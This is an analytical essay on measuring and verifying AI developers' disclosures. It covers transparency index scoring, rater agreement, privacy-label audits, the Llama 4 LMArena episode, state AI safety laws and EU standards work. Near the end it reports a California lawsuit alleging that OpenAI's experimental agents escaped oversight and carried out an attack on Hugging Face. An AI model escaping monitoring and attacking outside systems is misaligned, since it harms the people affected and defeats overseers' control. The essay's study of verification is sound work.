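The first two editions used the same indicators but gathered information differently. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), companies reported on themselves and could include facts they had never published. On average, they gave new information about 16.6 indicators. If each of these earned a point, the average score without them would have been about 41, not far above the previous year's 37. The new information did become public, so the rise in scores was partly real, but the index itself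 produced much of it.

Between 2024 and 2025 the indicators, companies, reporting method and models all changed. Holding the companies constant removes most of the fall. These are the nine that appear in both editions:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 |
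| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| Average | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |

(One passage of the 2025 paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but only the figures above fit the reported average.)

The average score of these nine developers fell by 6 points, while the average for the whole index fell by 17. The five developers that left the index after 2024 had averaged about 63. The four that joined, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5.

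Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. The average score of the remaining seven companies fell only from 56 to 54, which is too small a change to interpret when 55 of the indicators are new. Some of the older indicators also became stricter. A company could once earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, but now it has to list the ones it specifically optimised for in the later stages of training.

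Five of those seven companies lost points, but the average hides this because IBM and Writer gained so many. Transparency also falls when a company stops writing a report, even if that makes the scores harder to compare. Specific facts that companies have stopped disclosing are better evidence of decline, because they don't depend on the design of the index. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025, and OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider.

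### How often two scorers agree

In 2025 the two scorers made 1,300 pairs of judgements and differed on 138, an agreement of 89.4%. That sounds high, but scorers who paid no attention to the evidence would also agree on many items by luck. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, allows for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each scorer awarded points at their usual rate regardless of the item. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

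Suppose two scorers assess 200 items. Both award the point on 65 and both refuse it on 105. Each is alone in awarding it on another 15. Each scorer has therefore awarded 80 points, or 40%, and they agree on 170 items, or 85%. By chance, both would award the point on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of items and both would refuse it on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, so pₑ is 0.52. This gives:

κ = (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.69

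The published percentages allow only an estimate of kappa for the index. The average score in 2025, before the companies responded, was about 31 out of 100. If both scorers awarded points at that rate, they would agree by chance about 57% of the time, and their actual agreement of 89.4% gives a kappa of about 0.75. By the usual rules of thumb, this is good agreement for judgements about documents.

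Kappa depends heavily on how often scorers award points. If two scorers each award 95% of the points to a company like IBM, they would be expected to agree on 90.5% of items by chance. Agreeing on 90 items out of 100 would then give a kappa slightly below zero, even if both scorers were careful. Anyone who reports kappa for single companies should also report the raw agreement.

Two scorers can also agree when both have missed a relevant document. For the six companies that didn't write reports, Wan and colleagues compared their own search with an AI agent's. On average, the agent missed information that people had found on 8 indicators per company, but found more than they had on 13. It also returned irrelevant material, so people had to check everything it found.

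A missed document can only lower a score, while disagreements between scorers can raise or lower it and partly cancel out. The index therefore probably gives too low a score to companies that neither write a report nor reply to the draft. A buyer might reasonably consider information hardly available if a team of specialists can't find it, but a score based on that view measures how easy information is to find as well as whether it exists.

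*What Carries Forward?* (2026) applied the index's requirements for training data and methods to 41 releases, using ChatGPT to draft the scores. Two of its authors checked every score, but the second reviewed existing records instead of scoring the releases independently. The paper rightly gives no figure for agreement between reviewers, because a reviewer who can see someone else's answer tends to accept it.

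### Two developers with 50 points each

Suppose developer F satisfies all 34 upstream indicators in the 2025 index and 16 of the 30 about the model. Developer G satisfies the other 14 about the model and all 36 downstream indicators. Both score 50 without satisfying any of the same indicators. F has told the public how it built its model, while G has told the public how people may use its model and what happens when something goes wrong.

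F and G have equal totals because each satisfied a different half of the list. That makes them equally transparent only if the two halves are interchangeable, and for most readers they aren't. A publisher who suspects that a developer copied its books needs F's disclosures. The finance office needs G's because it wants to know who will see its suppliers' invoices and how to report a fault.

Real pairs are less extreme, but developers with similar scores can still disclose different things. In 2025, Google scored 41 and Amazon 39, but they differed on 18 indicators. Google satisfied ten of these and Amazon the other eight.

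Wan and colleagues report the simple matching coefficient, which is the share of indicators on which two companies have the same result. It is 0.82 for Google and Amazon and would be 0 for F and G. The coefficient can mislead for companies with low scores because it counts indicators on which neither company scores as matches. Midjourney and xAI both scored 14 and matched on 88 indicators. They therefore differed on 12, six in each direction, and had only eight of their 14 points in common.

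Ranking companies by total score is easiest to defend when one company satisfies every indicator that another does and more, because it then ranks at least as high however the indicators are weighted. Anthropic and OpenAI nearly fit this case, since Anthropic satisfied 13 indicators that OpenAI did not, and OpenAI satisfied only two that Anthropic did not. One of those two was a policy on keeping and deleting data, so an office that cares about this above all could still rank OpenAI above Anthropic, despite its total being 11 points lower.

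Other lists of criteria produce different rankings. *Silent Updates* (2026) scored nine providers on what they disclose and let others verify after a model's release. OpenAI came first with 23 points, or 62%, and Meta came last with 8. In the 2025 index, OpenAI was seventh of 13. The two studies cover different sets of companies, but the contrast is large enough that any claim about "the most transparent developer" should name the list it relies on.

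*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scores models instead of companies. It uses 21 questions drawn from the documentation requirements of the EU AI Act. The 39 models scored between 18 and 38 out of a possible 42. Apertus 70B, which its Swiss developers designed to comply with the Act, scored highest. Eight models from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI tied for third place with 31, so a buyer can't use the score to choose between them.

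### Equal weights

Every indicator in the index is worth one point, so a topic's weight depends on how many indicators the designers wrote for it. In 2025, the index had 12 indicators for the acquisition of training data, nine for computing resources and five for risks.

The choice of which indicators to count can change how developers rank. Ten indicators cover risks and the measures against them. On these alone, IBM would score 9, Anthropic and OpenAI 7 each, AI21 Labs 6 and Writer 4. On the full index, Writer scores 37 points higher than OpenAI because it discloses far more about its data, its computing and the use of its model.

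A milder change of weights has little effect on the ranking. Wan and colleagues also report each company's average score across 15 larger topics, weighting each topic equally. On this measure, Amazon moves ahead of Google, Meta ahead of DeepSeek, and xAI narrowly ahead of Midjourney, but the other companies keep their places. The broad grouping into high, middle and low scorers is therefore more trustworthy than the order within a group.

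Readers who disagree with the index's weights can apply their own, because Bommasani and colleagues released all the indicators, scores and justifications. Later editions added a report for each company. A finance office, for example, can count only the 20 indicators that concern it. This is better than defending one set of weights for everyone, though most people who quote the index quote the total.

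### Long answers and writing to the list

A second objection is that companies can earn points by writing a lot. Yes-or-no scoring limits this, since even the longest answer to an item earns at most one point. Companies' answers have still grown longer, which Wan and colleagues attribute mainly to their own instructions, which asked for self-contained answers instead of links to other documents. They found that the longer answers addressed the required details more directly. This reply is plausible, but it is based on reading the answers, which doesn't test whether length affects scores.

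Effort has a clearer effect on scores than length. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and the other six averaged 25. To check how much of this gap was due to the reports, Wan and colleagues compared the two groups on six indicators that depend on something inherently public, such as released model weights or terms of use. The companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 out of 6 on these, and the others averaged 3.5. The report writers were therefore more open to begin with, but by a smaller margin than their total scores suggest.

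Since 2025, a developer that lacks some information because another firm holds it can also earn a point by saying so and naming the firm. The company Writer got full marks for usage data, although no company gave detailed statistics on how much its model was used. Writer and IBM, which sell to businesses, had explained that they lacked information from the firms that deploy their models. The rule is fair to developers, which can't disclose what they don't know, but a reader who wants the statistics can't tell from the score whether they were disclosed.

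The hardest objection to answer is that companies will tailor their disclosures to the indicators. In 2025 the researchers gave companies an example of a good answer for each indicator, and IBM copied the format of the examples in almost all of its answers. IBM's score of 95 therefore shows that it supplied the information the researchers requested, but is weaker evidence of its openness on other subjects.

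Wan and colleagues accept that the index influences what it measures, because they intend it to change how companies behave as well as to study them. If IBM publishes the cost of its model only to satisfy an indicator, the public still learns the figure, which IBM puts at $10 million. The researchers also replace indicators that have become too easy to satisfy, though each replacement makes it harder to compare one year with the next.

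This reply works only for information that the index scores. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI disclosed significantly more than Anthropic about effects on users' mental health after release, but the index has no indicator for these effects. A company that chose what to disclose only to raise its score would have no reason to publish such information.

The index counts private disclosures only if the company makes them public in its report. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) notes that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly direct information to private recipients. If a developer sends full test results to a regulator and publishes nothing, IEEE 7001's levels for certifiers could reflect that disclosure, but the index would not. The index measures openness to the public, which is narrower than the ISO/IEC definition of transparency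 to "relevant stakeholders".

A developer can release a model's weights without disclosing much else about it. Anyone can then download the model and test it, but the weights don't come with a description of the training data. Five of the 13 companies in the 2025 index had released the weights of their main model. Of these, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged about 80, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta averaged about 30. *What Carries Forward?* found a similar division among the 41 releases it covered. Those with only open weights satisfied between 1 and 10 of 24 requirements on training, while those that were open source or reproducible satisfied between 14 and 18.

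### Scoring a single kind of report

A list of 100 items can't cover any one subject in depth. One indicator in the 2025 index is whether the developer evaluated the model's risks before release and published the results at release. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI satisfied it. A reader who wants to judge the quality of such an evaluation needs much more detail, such as what the test covered, how the testers ran the model and how well human experts did on the same questions.

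*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, covers what developers publish about tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its first version has 28 criteria in six categories, with "gold standard" examples of good reporting. Developers can use it as a checklist while writing, and outsiders can use it to judge a finished report.

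Its narrow scope avoids some of the index's problems. All 28 criteria serve readers who want to assess the quality of an evaluation, so two reports with equal totals are less likely to be useful to entirely different people. Specialised criteria can also allow for cases where disclosure is dangerous. The index counts a risk evaluation as reproducible only if the developer publishes its code and prompts, and only IBM met that condition. Withholding some of the prompts may be the responsible choice when they concern making a pathogen, but a general index cannot give credit for that.

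A high STREAM score would measure only the quality of the report, so a developer could score well with a full and clear account of a weak test. STREAM is meant to let experts notice that weakness. The score also covers only one kind of danger, so it doesn't show how the same developer reports its tests for cyberattacks.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the STREAM standard with three reports from spring 2025 on leading models. Developers wrote these reports before STREAM was published, so they could not have tailored them to its criteria. They can tailor later reports, so a rise in scores could mean fuller reporting, closer attention to the checklist, or both.

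## Testing whether disclosures are true, understood and useful

An evaluator has to check a disclosure document against the facts, check readers' answers to questions about the document against its contents, and compare decisions made with and without it. Counting the disclosed items doesn't show whether any of them is correct. The vendor of the invoice model could fill in every heading on a checklist and still get its error rate wrong, or give the right rate deep in a long document in terms that no clerk can follow. Even a correct and readable document may not change how the office uses the model.

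### Rerunning a published test

Anyone with access to a model can rerun the test behind a claim. Suppose a vendor reports 95% accuracy on 400 invoices, and an office gets 91% on another 400 of the same kind. The standard error of the difference is √(0.95 × 0.05/400 + 0.91 × 0.09/400), or 1.8 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a gap of 4 points or more about 3% of the time, so the office has good reason to question the vendor's figure, though it would have little reason to if it had got 93%.

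A gap doesn't prove that the vendor was dishonest, because the office may have used different instructions or another version of the model. Keller and colleagues note that reports of model performance often lack details needed to assess their validity. Without those details, an outsider can't tell whether the gap comes from a false claim or a different set-up.

In April 2025, a published score turned out to come from a different model than the one its developer had released. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, on LMArena, a platform where people vote on replies from competing chatbots, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. When Meta released the public version, users noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled replies seen on LMArena. Meta had entered a customised version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental".

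LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the contests, with the prompts, the replies and people's preferences. The Decoder (2025) reports that the experimental model consistently gave longer and more heavily formatted replies and often used emoticons. LMArena also tested the public version, which did worse than several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AiNews.

The second place was a real result for the model that took part, but it was a mistake to treat it as a measurement of the model that people could download. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Meta had labelled its entry experimental and that the rules did not specifically forbid custom versions. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, LMArena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. LMArena changed its policies as a result.

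Outsiders could settle this case because Meta had released the public model and LMArena had kept the votes. The finance office has neither advantage if the vendor runs the model on its own servers. It can at least ask the vendor which exact version produced each published score and insist on buying that version.

### Claims that only records can settle

Running the invoice model won't show where its training data came from or how long the vendor stores suppliers' bank details. Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML Reference Document*, a guide to documenting machine learning systems, gives an example of how a statement about data storage can be wrong without anyone lying. One team writes that the system keeps no logs, unaware that an upstream team keeps them. The guide recommends a rigorous internal audit before publication to catch errors like this. To check the claim, an outsider would need to see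 the logs or the settings that control them.

App-store privacy labels are a much larger-scale example of companies describing their own practices. In December 2020, Apple began requiring developers to state what data their apps collect and how they use it. *Longitudinal Analysis of Privacy Labels in the Apple App Store* (2022) followed more than 1.6 million apps from July 2021 to October 2022. Nearly two years after the requirement began, only 70.1% of apps had labels, and the developers of 41.8% of the labelled apps claimed to collect no data.

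The researchers did not inspect the apps, but they thought many developers had probably chosen "Data Not Collected" because they had to choose something. Nearly all developers who added a label during the study left it unchanged, and most changes disclosed more data collection. An index that counted labels without checking whether they were true would have shown steady progress over this period, since the share of apps with a label rose by 28%.

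*Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023) compared the labels of roughly half a million apps with the apps' privacy policies. This comparison is practical on a large scale, but it only shows whether a developer's two documents agree, and both could contain the same error. *Lalaine* (2022) compared the labels of 5,102 apps with the data flows in the software itself. It documented labels that did not comply with Apple's requirements and analysed why. This kind of test can still miss data that an app may send only in situations the test never triggers.

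The finance office could copy both methods. It could first compare the vendor's model card (a document describing the model) with its contract and terms of service, which takes only a few hours. It could then pick claims at random and ask the vendor for the records behind them. If it checks 60 claims and all are correct, it can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that no more than about 5% of the vendor's claims are false. The office should still list any false claims it finds, because a wrong release date matters less than a wrong statement about who can read the invoices.

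### Whether readers understand the document

Researchers have often studied documentation by asking readers what they think of it. *Interactive Model Cards* (2022) sought 20 participants for hour-long interviews. Each person explored a standard model card while thinking aloud about what information they wanted, whether it was there and how they would like to see it. They then did the same with an interactive version and compared the two. Such interviews are good for finding missing or confusing information. But the study didn't measure how accurately people understood either card, and everyone saw the standard card first, so practice may have made the interactive one seem easier.

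*BenchmarkCards* (2024) tested truth and usefulness separately. The researchers had GPT-4o mini draft 100 cards describing AI benchmarks from published papers. They asked the benchmarks' authors whether the cards were correct and complete, and interviewed ten benchmark users about whether the cards were understandable and useful.

This division of labour is sensible because authors can spot factual errors that users would miss, and users can say which terms confuse them. But ten interviews are too few to show how a wider group would react. Even if all ten users had found the cards clear, the true share of similar users who would find them clear could be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. Users can also find a card clear without understanding it, as the experiments on model explanations showed.

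A comprehension test has right and wrong answers. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), which studied explanations of simple models, used a question format that would work equally well for model cards. Participants judged one statement about information in the explanation, where the right answer was "true" or "false", and another about information it left out, where the right answer was "cannot infer". The second statement detects over-interpretation, in which a reader understands the explanation but concludes more than it supports.

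For the finance office, the card might give the model's accuracy on typed invoices but not on handwritten ones. A clerk who can repeat the figure for typed invoices has understood that part of the card, but one who applies it to handwritten invoices has over-interpreted it and will probably trust the model where nobody has tested it.

The two scores should stay separate. Suppose the office randomly gives half its clerks the vendor's full card and the other half a one-page summary, and asks everyone the same questions (these results are invented):

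| Document | Right on stated information | Right on missing information | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full card | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| One-page summary | 90% | 40% | 65% |

The average scores are close, but clerks with the full card overlooked facts it contained, while clerks with the summary assumed facts it did not contain. The summary probably needs a list of what the vendor did not test. Average scores can also overstate how well a careless reader understood the document, since anyone who answers "cannot infer" every time gets 50% without reading it.

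### Whether the document improves a forecast or a decision

A clerk can answer every question about a card correctly and still do nothing differently. The office can test whether the card is useful as it would test explanations, by comparing the Brier scores of clerks who forecast the model's failures with and without the card.

Suppose the model gets 80% of invoices right. Half the invoices come from regular suppliers, where it is right 90% of the time, and half from new suppliers, where it is right 70% of the time. Clerks who haven't read the card expect the model to succeed every time, so their Brier score is 0.20. The card gives the model's accuracy for each type of supplier, and clerks who use those figures as their forecasts score 0.15, which is 25% lower.

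A clerk who knew only the overall accuracy would already score 0.16, so that result is less impressive than it sounds. A fair experiment should include a group that gets only the overall accuracy. Otherwise, gains from that one figure will be attributed to the rest of the card.

Forecasts matter to the office because they affect which amounts it checks. Suppose a check costs £3 and always finds any error, and a missed error costs £20. It is then worth checking any invoice with more than a 15% chance of being wrong.

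| What the clerk knows | Brier score | Invoices checked | Cost per 1,000 invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and expects success | 0.20 | None | £4,000 |
| Overall accuracy | 0.16 | All | £3,000 |
| Accuracy by type of supplier | 0.15 | New suppliers only | £2,500 |

The breakdown by supplier barely changes the Brier score, yet it saves £500 per 1,000 invoices compared with the overall figure. The saving depends on the buyer's costs. If an uncaught error cost £40, the office would check every invoice with or without the breakdown, so the more detailed card would improve the forecasts without saving any money.

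It still matters whether the card is true. If it falsely claimed 98% accuracy for both kinds of supplier, clerks who believed it would check nothing, and the cost would return to £4,000. They might also be harder to correct than clerks with no card, because they could cite the card as evidence.

Privacy labels offer some evidence that people act on disclosures. *Honesty is the Best Policy* cites research finding that demand for apps fell when labels disclosed that the apps collected sensitive information. This shows that the labels changed decisions, but not that people ended up with apps that suited them better. Developers can therefore lose customers by labeling their apps honestly, which gives them a reason to underreport what they collect. Verification becomes more important as disclosures become more useful to buyers.

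### What state laws make checkable

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to developers of AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), prohibits them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their safety frameworks and must not misstate whether they follow them. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

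The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of an incident in which a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, for example by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. This definition would not cover a false accuracy figure for an invoice model.

SB 53 also makes statements easier to check by requiring large developers to be specific. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Contracts and access records can show whether an outside evaluator tested the model, whereas nobody can verify a statement that a company "takes safety seriously". Developers may redact sensitive material, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as security allows, and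 keep the original for five years, so an investigator can compare the two versions later.

Enforcement is limited. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just large enough to count as a large developer. Amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Late amendments removed independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, according to another analysis from the California Legislature.

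Illinois has since adopted the audits that California dropped. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and the law takes effect in January 2027, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The annual audits begin in January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York, which has a similar law, requires annual audits.

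The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations, assesses the developer's internal controls and explains what evidence the audit used. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

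The audit covers the part of the Act that bans false statements, so an auditor has grounds to compare a published claim with the developer's test records. However, the Act doesn't explicitly require auditors to rerun any tests. Developers also write their own frameworks, so a developer could pass by following a weak one. The Act requires machine-readable summaries of risk assessments "to facilitate verification of model claims". These summaries will make it easier to collect and compare claims from different developers, but someone will still have to check whether the claims are true.

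California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, but in fact ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The claim of constant oversight can be checked against monitoring logs, which should show which systems someone was watching and when.

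The complaint also states that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably" and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". Both can be true, because an outcome can be foreseeable even when the particular actions that lead to it are not.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He added that the suit appeared to single OpenAI out over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. No court has yet tested the allegations.

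### What auditors can see and the public cannot

Full disclosure can do harm. Partnership on AI warns that publishing the details of an evaluation can help malicious actors manipulate the system, and that information about the system's weaknesses needs careful review before release. It also notes that some activist groups hack systems to expose problems and protect vulnerable people, so disclosing weaknesses has benefits as well as risks.

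Developers also object that disclosure destroys trade secrets. In December 2025, Elon Musk's xAI sued to block a different California law, which requires developers of generative AI to reveal their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports xAI's argument that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public".

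The usual reply is that an auditor can inspect what the public can't. SB 315 gives auditors access to all materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents. To protect secrets, developers can require auditors to work on site, keep what they see confidential and limit their notes. This answers much of the objection, since an auditor can confirm that a dangerous test took place and that the published result matches the records, without revealing the test itself.

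The public then has to trust the auditor. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, who may want to be hired again next year even though the fee can't depend on the findings. Limits on notes and copies would also make it harder for a second auditor to check the first one's work. A regulator could address this by having two auditors independently examine the same sample of claims and publishing how often they agreed, as the Foundation Model Transparency Index does for its scorers.

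Access that the law guarantees in advance may still be better than access an investigator has to fight for. California accuses OpenAI in its complaint of answering subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, which quotes a report by CyberScoop. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. If the accusation is true, even a state government can have trouble getting the records it needs to check a developer's claims.

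Much of what a buyer needs to know isn't secret. For example, the invoice model's error rate for new suppliers reveals almost nothing about how the vendor built the model. If a test's questions have to stay private, the office can write its own set of invoices and keep the answers from the vendor, which also prevents the vendor from training the model on them.

Punishing false statements may also encourage silence. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that companies will avoid talking about catastrophic risk in case a court finds something they said misleading. The good-faith exemption reduces this danger, and large developers can't stay completely silent because they have to publish their frameworks and risk summaries. But they can keep those documents short and stop discussing risk in interviews and blog posts, which the law doesn't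 require. Researchers could look for this by comparing how often developers volunteered statements about risk before and after September 2025, although the incidents of 2026 would make any change hard to attribute to the law.

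## Why standards bodies are asked for test methods, and what they have produced

Under Illinois' audit law, auditors will check a developer partly against its own safety framework, and vendors that publish accuracy figures have often chosen the tests themselves. Governments have therefore asked standards organisations and metrology institutes for shared methods, so that different assessors can test a system in the same way.

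A complete test method defines the property, gives a procedure for measuring it and sets a pass mark. The method for testing shop scales does all three. The property is weight, an inspector tests the scale with a known weight, and the scale passes if its error is within a legal limit.

### What governments have asked for

The EU AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. An invoice reader probably wouldn't count as one, but suppose the vendor also sells the city a model that ranks job applicants. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists employment among the high-risk uses. The Act requires such a model to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout its life, but doesn't give a figure for either.

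The Act's preamble says the Commission should encourage "the development of benchmarks and measurement methodologies for AI systems" together with organisations such as "metrology and benchmarking authorities", according to the text in Holistic AI's *Recital 74*. The preamble isn't binding, but Article 15(2) gives the Commission the same task in the body of the Act. Recital 74 also refers to legal metrology, the law on measuring instruments such as shop scales, which is meant to make measurements accurate and commercial transactions transparent and fair.

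The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) asks CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, for standards in ten areas, including transparency, accuracy, robustness and conformity assessment. Where applicable, the standards must include testing procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria and implementable methods to assess compliance".

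The request is much more specific about accuracy than about transparency. Developers must choose accuracy metrics, declare them, measure them reliably and validate that they are effective. "Accuracy" here means a system's ability to do the task it was designed for, and the share of right answers is only one way to measure it. For transparency, CEN and CENELEC only have to cover everything in Article 13 of the Act, and don't have to specify a metric.

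The request doesn't mention predictability. The closest requirement is consistent performance, but a model can perform consistently and still make errors that nobody foresees, as the consistent invoice model did.

In the United States, the main request for test methods goes to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A statute makes the institute responsible for research on measuring and assessing AI, including test methods and standards, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation Workshop Summary*, from a 2021 event. The Trump administration's strategy, America's AI Action Plan, goes further and, according to Keller and colleagues, puts the institute in charge of developing a "science of measuring and evaluating AI models". NIST's AI centre, CAISI, counts seventeen tasks that the plan gives it, among them measurement science and voluntary standards.

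None of these passages contains a request for a predictability metric. Jane Pinelis of the US Department of Defense came close to requesting one at the 2021 workshop, where she warned that a system's lack of performance guarantees could outweigh its benefits if people don't know or understand how it behaves.

One item in *Article 15*, a compliance checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, is whether a developer has completed and recorded robustness test reports that cover "safety and predictability". The yes-or-no answer depends on whether the reports exist, so a developer could answer yes even if its tests had found the system impossible to predict.

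### The argument for a shared test

The case for giving this work to a standards body runs as follows:

1. The law requires a system to have some property, such as accuracy, but doesn't specify how much is enough.
2. Someone must decide whether a particular system has enough of it. The procedure for showing that a product meets its requirements is called conformity assessment.
3. The decision is fair only if a second assessor would normally reach the same one, so assessors need a written test that gives repeatable results.
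4. Developers shouldn't write the test for their own products, because they gain from an easy one.
5. An independent body should therefore write it.

Assessors who use the same metric and pass mark can still reach different verdicts. Suppose a standard required an invoice model to get at least 90% of amounts right, and a model's true accuracy was 91%. Tested on 400 random invoices, the model would fail about a fifth of the time, and two assessors with separate samples of that size would disagree about a third of the time. With 4,000 invoices each, they would disagree less than 3% of the time. The written test therefore has to specify the sample size and what happens when a result is too close to call.

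Developers who choose their own tests can also overstate a model's accuracy without reporting a false number. Suppose a vendor's model is right 90% of the time, and the vendor tests it on 20 separate samples of 400 invoices. Each result has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, so the best of the 20 will be about 93% on average. If the vendor publishes only that result, it will overstate the model's accuracy by almost 3 points.

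A common test can also save money. At the 2021 workshop, Ellen Voorhees of NIST described the Text REtrieval Conference, which has built hundreds of collections of documents and queries for testing search and other language technology. She said a fairly modest public investment had led to much more research, because separate teams could test their work in the same setting.

The last step in the argument is the weakest, because a standards body isn't fully independent of developers. Its committees include industry experts, who know the systems best but also have an interest in keeping the tests easy. So the argument supports a more modest conclusion, that no single developer should make the decision.

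*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, says that standards may be unable to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. Instead, they should contain general requirements that make developers show that their own choices are "demonstrably appropriate and effective". The standardisation request also covers cases in which developers assess their own systems. The vendor of the applicant-ranking model might therefore choose the metric, set the threshold and carry out the assessment, though it would have to document and justify what it did.

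Requiring a vendor to record why it chose a 90% threshold is weaker than an independent test, but better than leaving the number unexplained, because a regulator can then ask why the vendor didn't choose 95%.

### Standardising a method too early

A standard can commit assessors to a method that researchers later find to be poor. Suppose a standard had required developers to report accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, without specifying the separator between worked examples in the prompt. Su and colleagues shifted the scores of small models by 18 to 29 points by changing that separator, so developers could have met the standard and still picked a separator that raised their scores.

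New models can also make a test obsolete. Panellists at the 2021 workshop noted that frontier models were changing faster than anyone could develop evaluations to reassure people about their quality. Jonathan Fiscus of NIST added that evaluators often have to invent new protocols for new technologies. He recommended starting with a small, solvable problem and expanding the test as the technology improves.

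Jack Clark of Anthropic told the same workshop that many somewhat reliable tests were better than a few very reliable ones. This makes sense for a developer that wants to learn about its model, but is harder to apply to a legal verdict. If an acceptable model has a 5% chance of failing each of 50 independent tests by chance, it has a 92% chance of failing at least one. A standard with many tests therefore needs a rule for combining the results, which can be as contentious as any of the tests.

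The standardisation request defines the "state of the art" as accepted good practice, which doesn't necessarily include research at an experimental stage. This definition would protect developers from having to use a method that might not work, but it could also exclude most of the newer ways of measuring predictability, such as training assessors or extrapolating from the riskiest prompts.

A better reply is to standardise the parts of a test that go out of date slowly. Whatever the benchmark, a standard can require assessors to state what they are measuring, describe how the sample was drawn, repeat the runs and give an error bar. These rules would let the finance office compare two vendors' results, though not determine whether a model is good enough. They would also have ruled out the unreported choice among 20 samples.

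### Value questions in technical committees

Choosing a metric can settle a political question. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs with the city, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are suitable. A model that recommends exactly the suitable applicants satisfies "equal opportunity", a fairness metric that requires suitable applicants from each group to have the same chance of selection, but it fails "demographic parity", which requires the groups to have the same overall selection rate. A common threshold for parity is a ratio of at least 0.8 between the rates, and here the ratio is 0.30/0.50 = 0.6.

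NIST's catalogue includes both metrics. Which one the city should use depends on what people think fairness requires and whether they trust the label "suitable", so statistics can't determine the choice. An engineer on a standards committee has no special authority to make it.

Risk standards raise a similar problem. The JRC brief warns that existing international work tends to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas the AI Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. With the ranking model, the city risks making a bad hire, while an applicant risks being unfairly rejected without anyone noticing.

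Campaigners also object to who takes part. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) argues that it is unclear how the Commission will check that standards serve the public interest when some participants' business models may not. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, complained to the EU's ombudsman about the process. The ombudsman responded with a letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, opening an inquiry into how the Commission does this when it has AI standards drawn up.

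The European Commission replied that it reviews harmonised standards before it publishes their references in the EU's Official Journal. It also asks CEN and CENELEC to report how they have included small businesses and groups that represent society. CEN and CENELEC (2025) say their AI committee has the widest participation of any European AI standards work, and that every national member and stakeholder can comment on a draft during its public enquiry.

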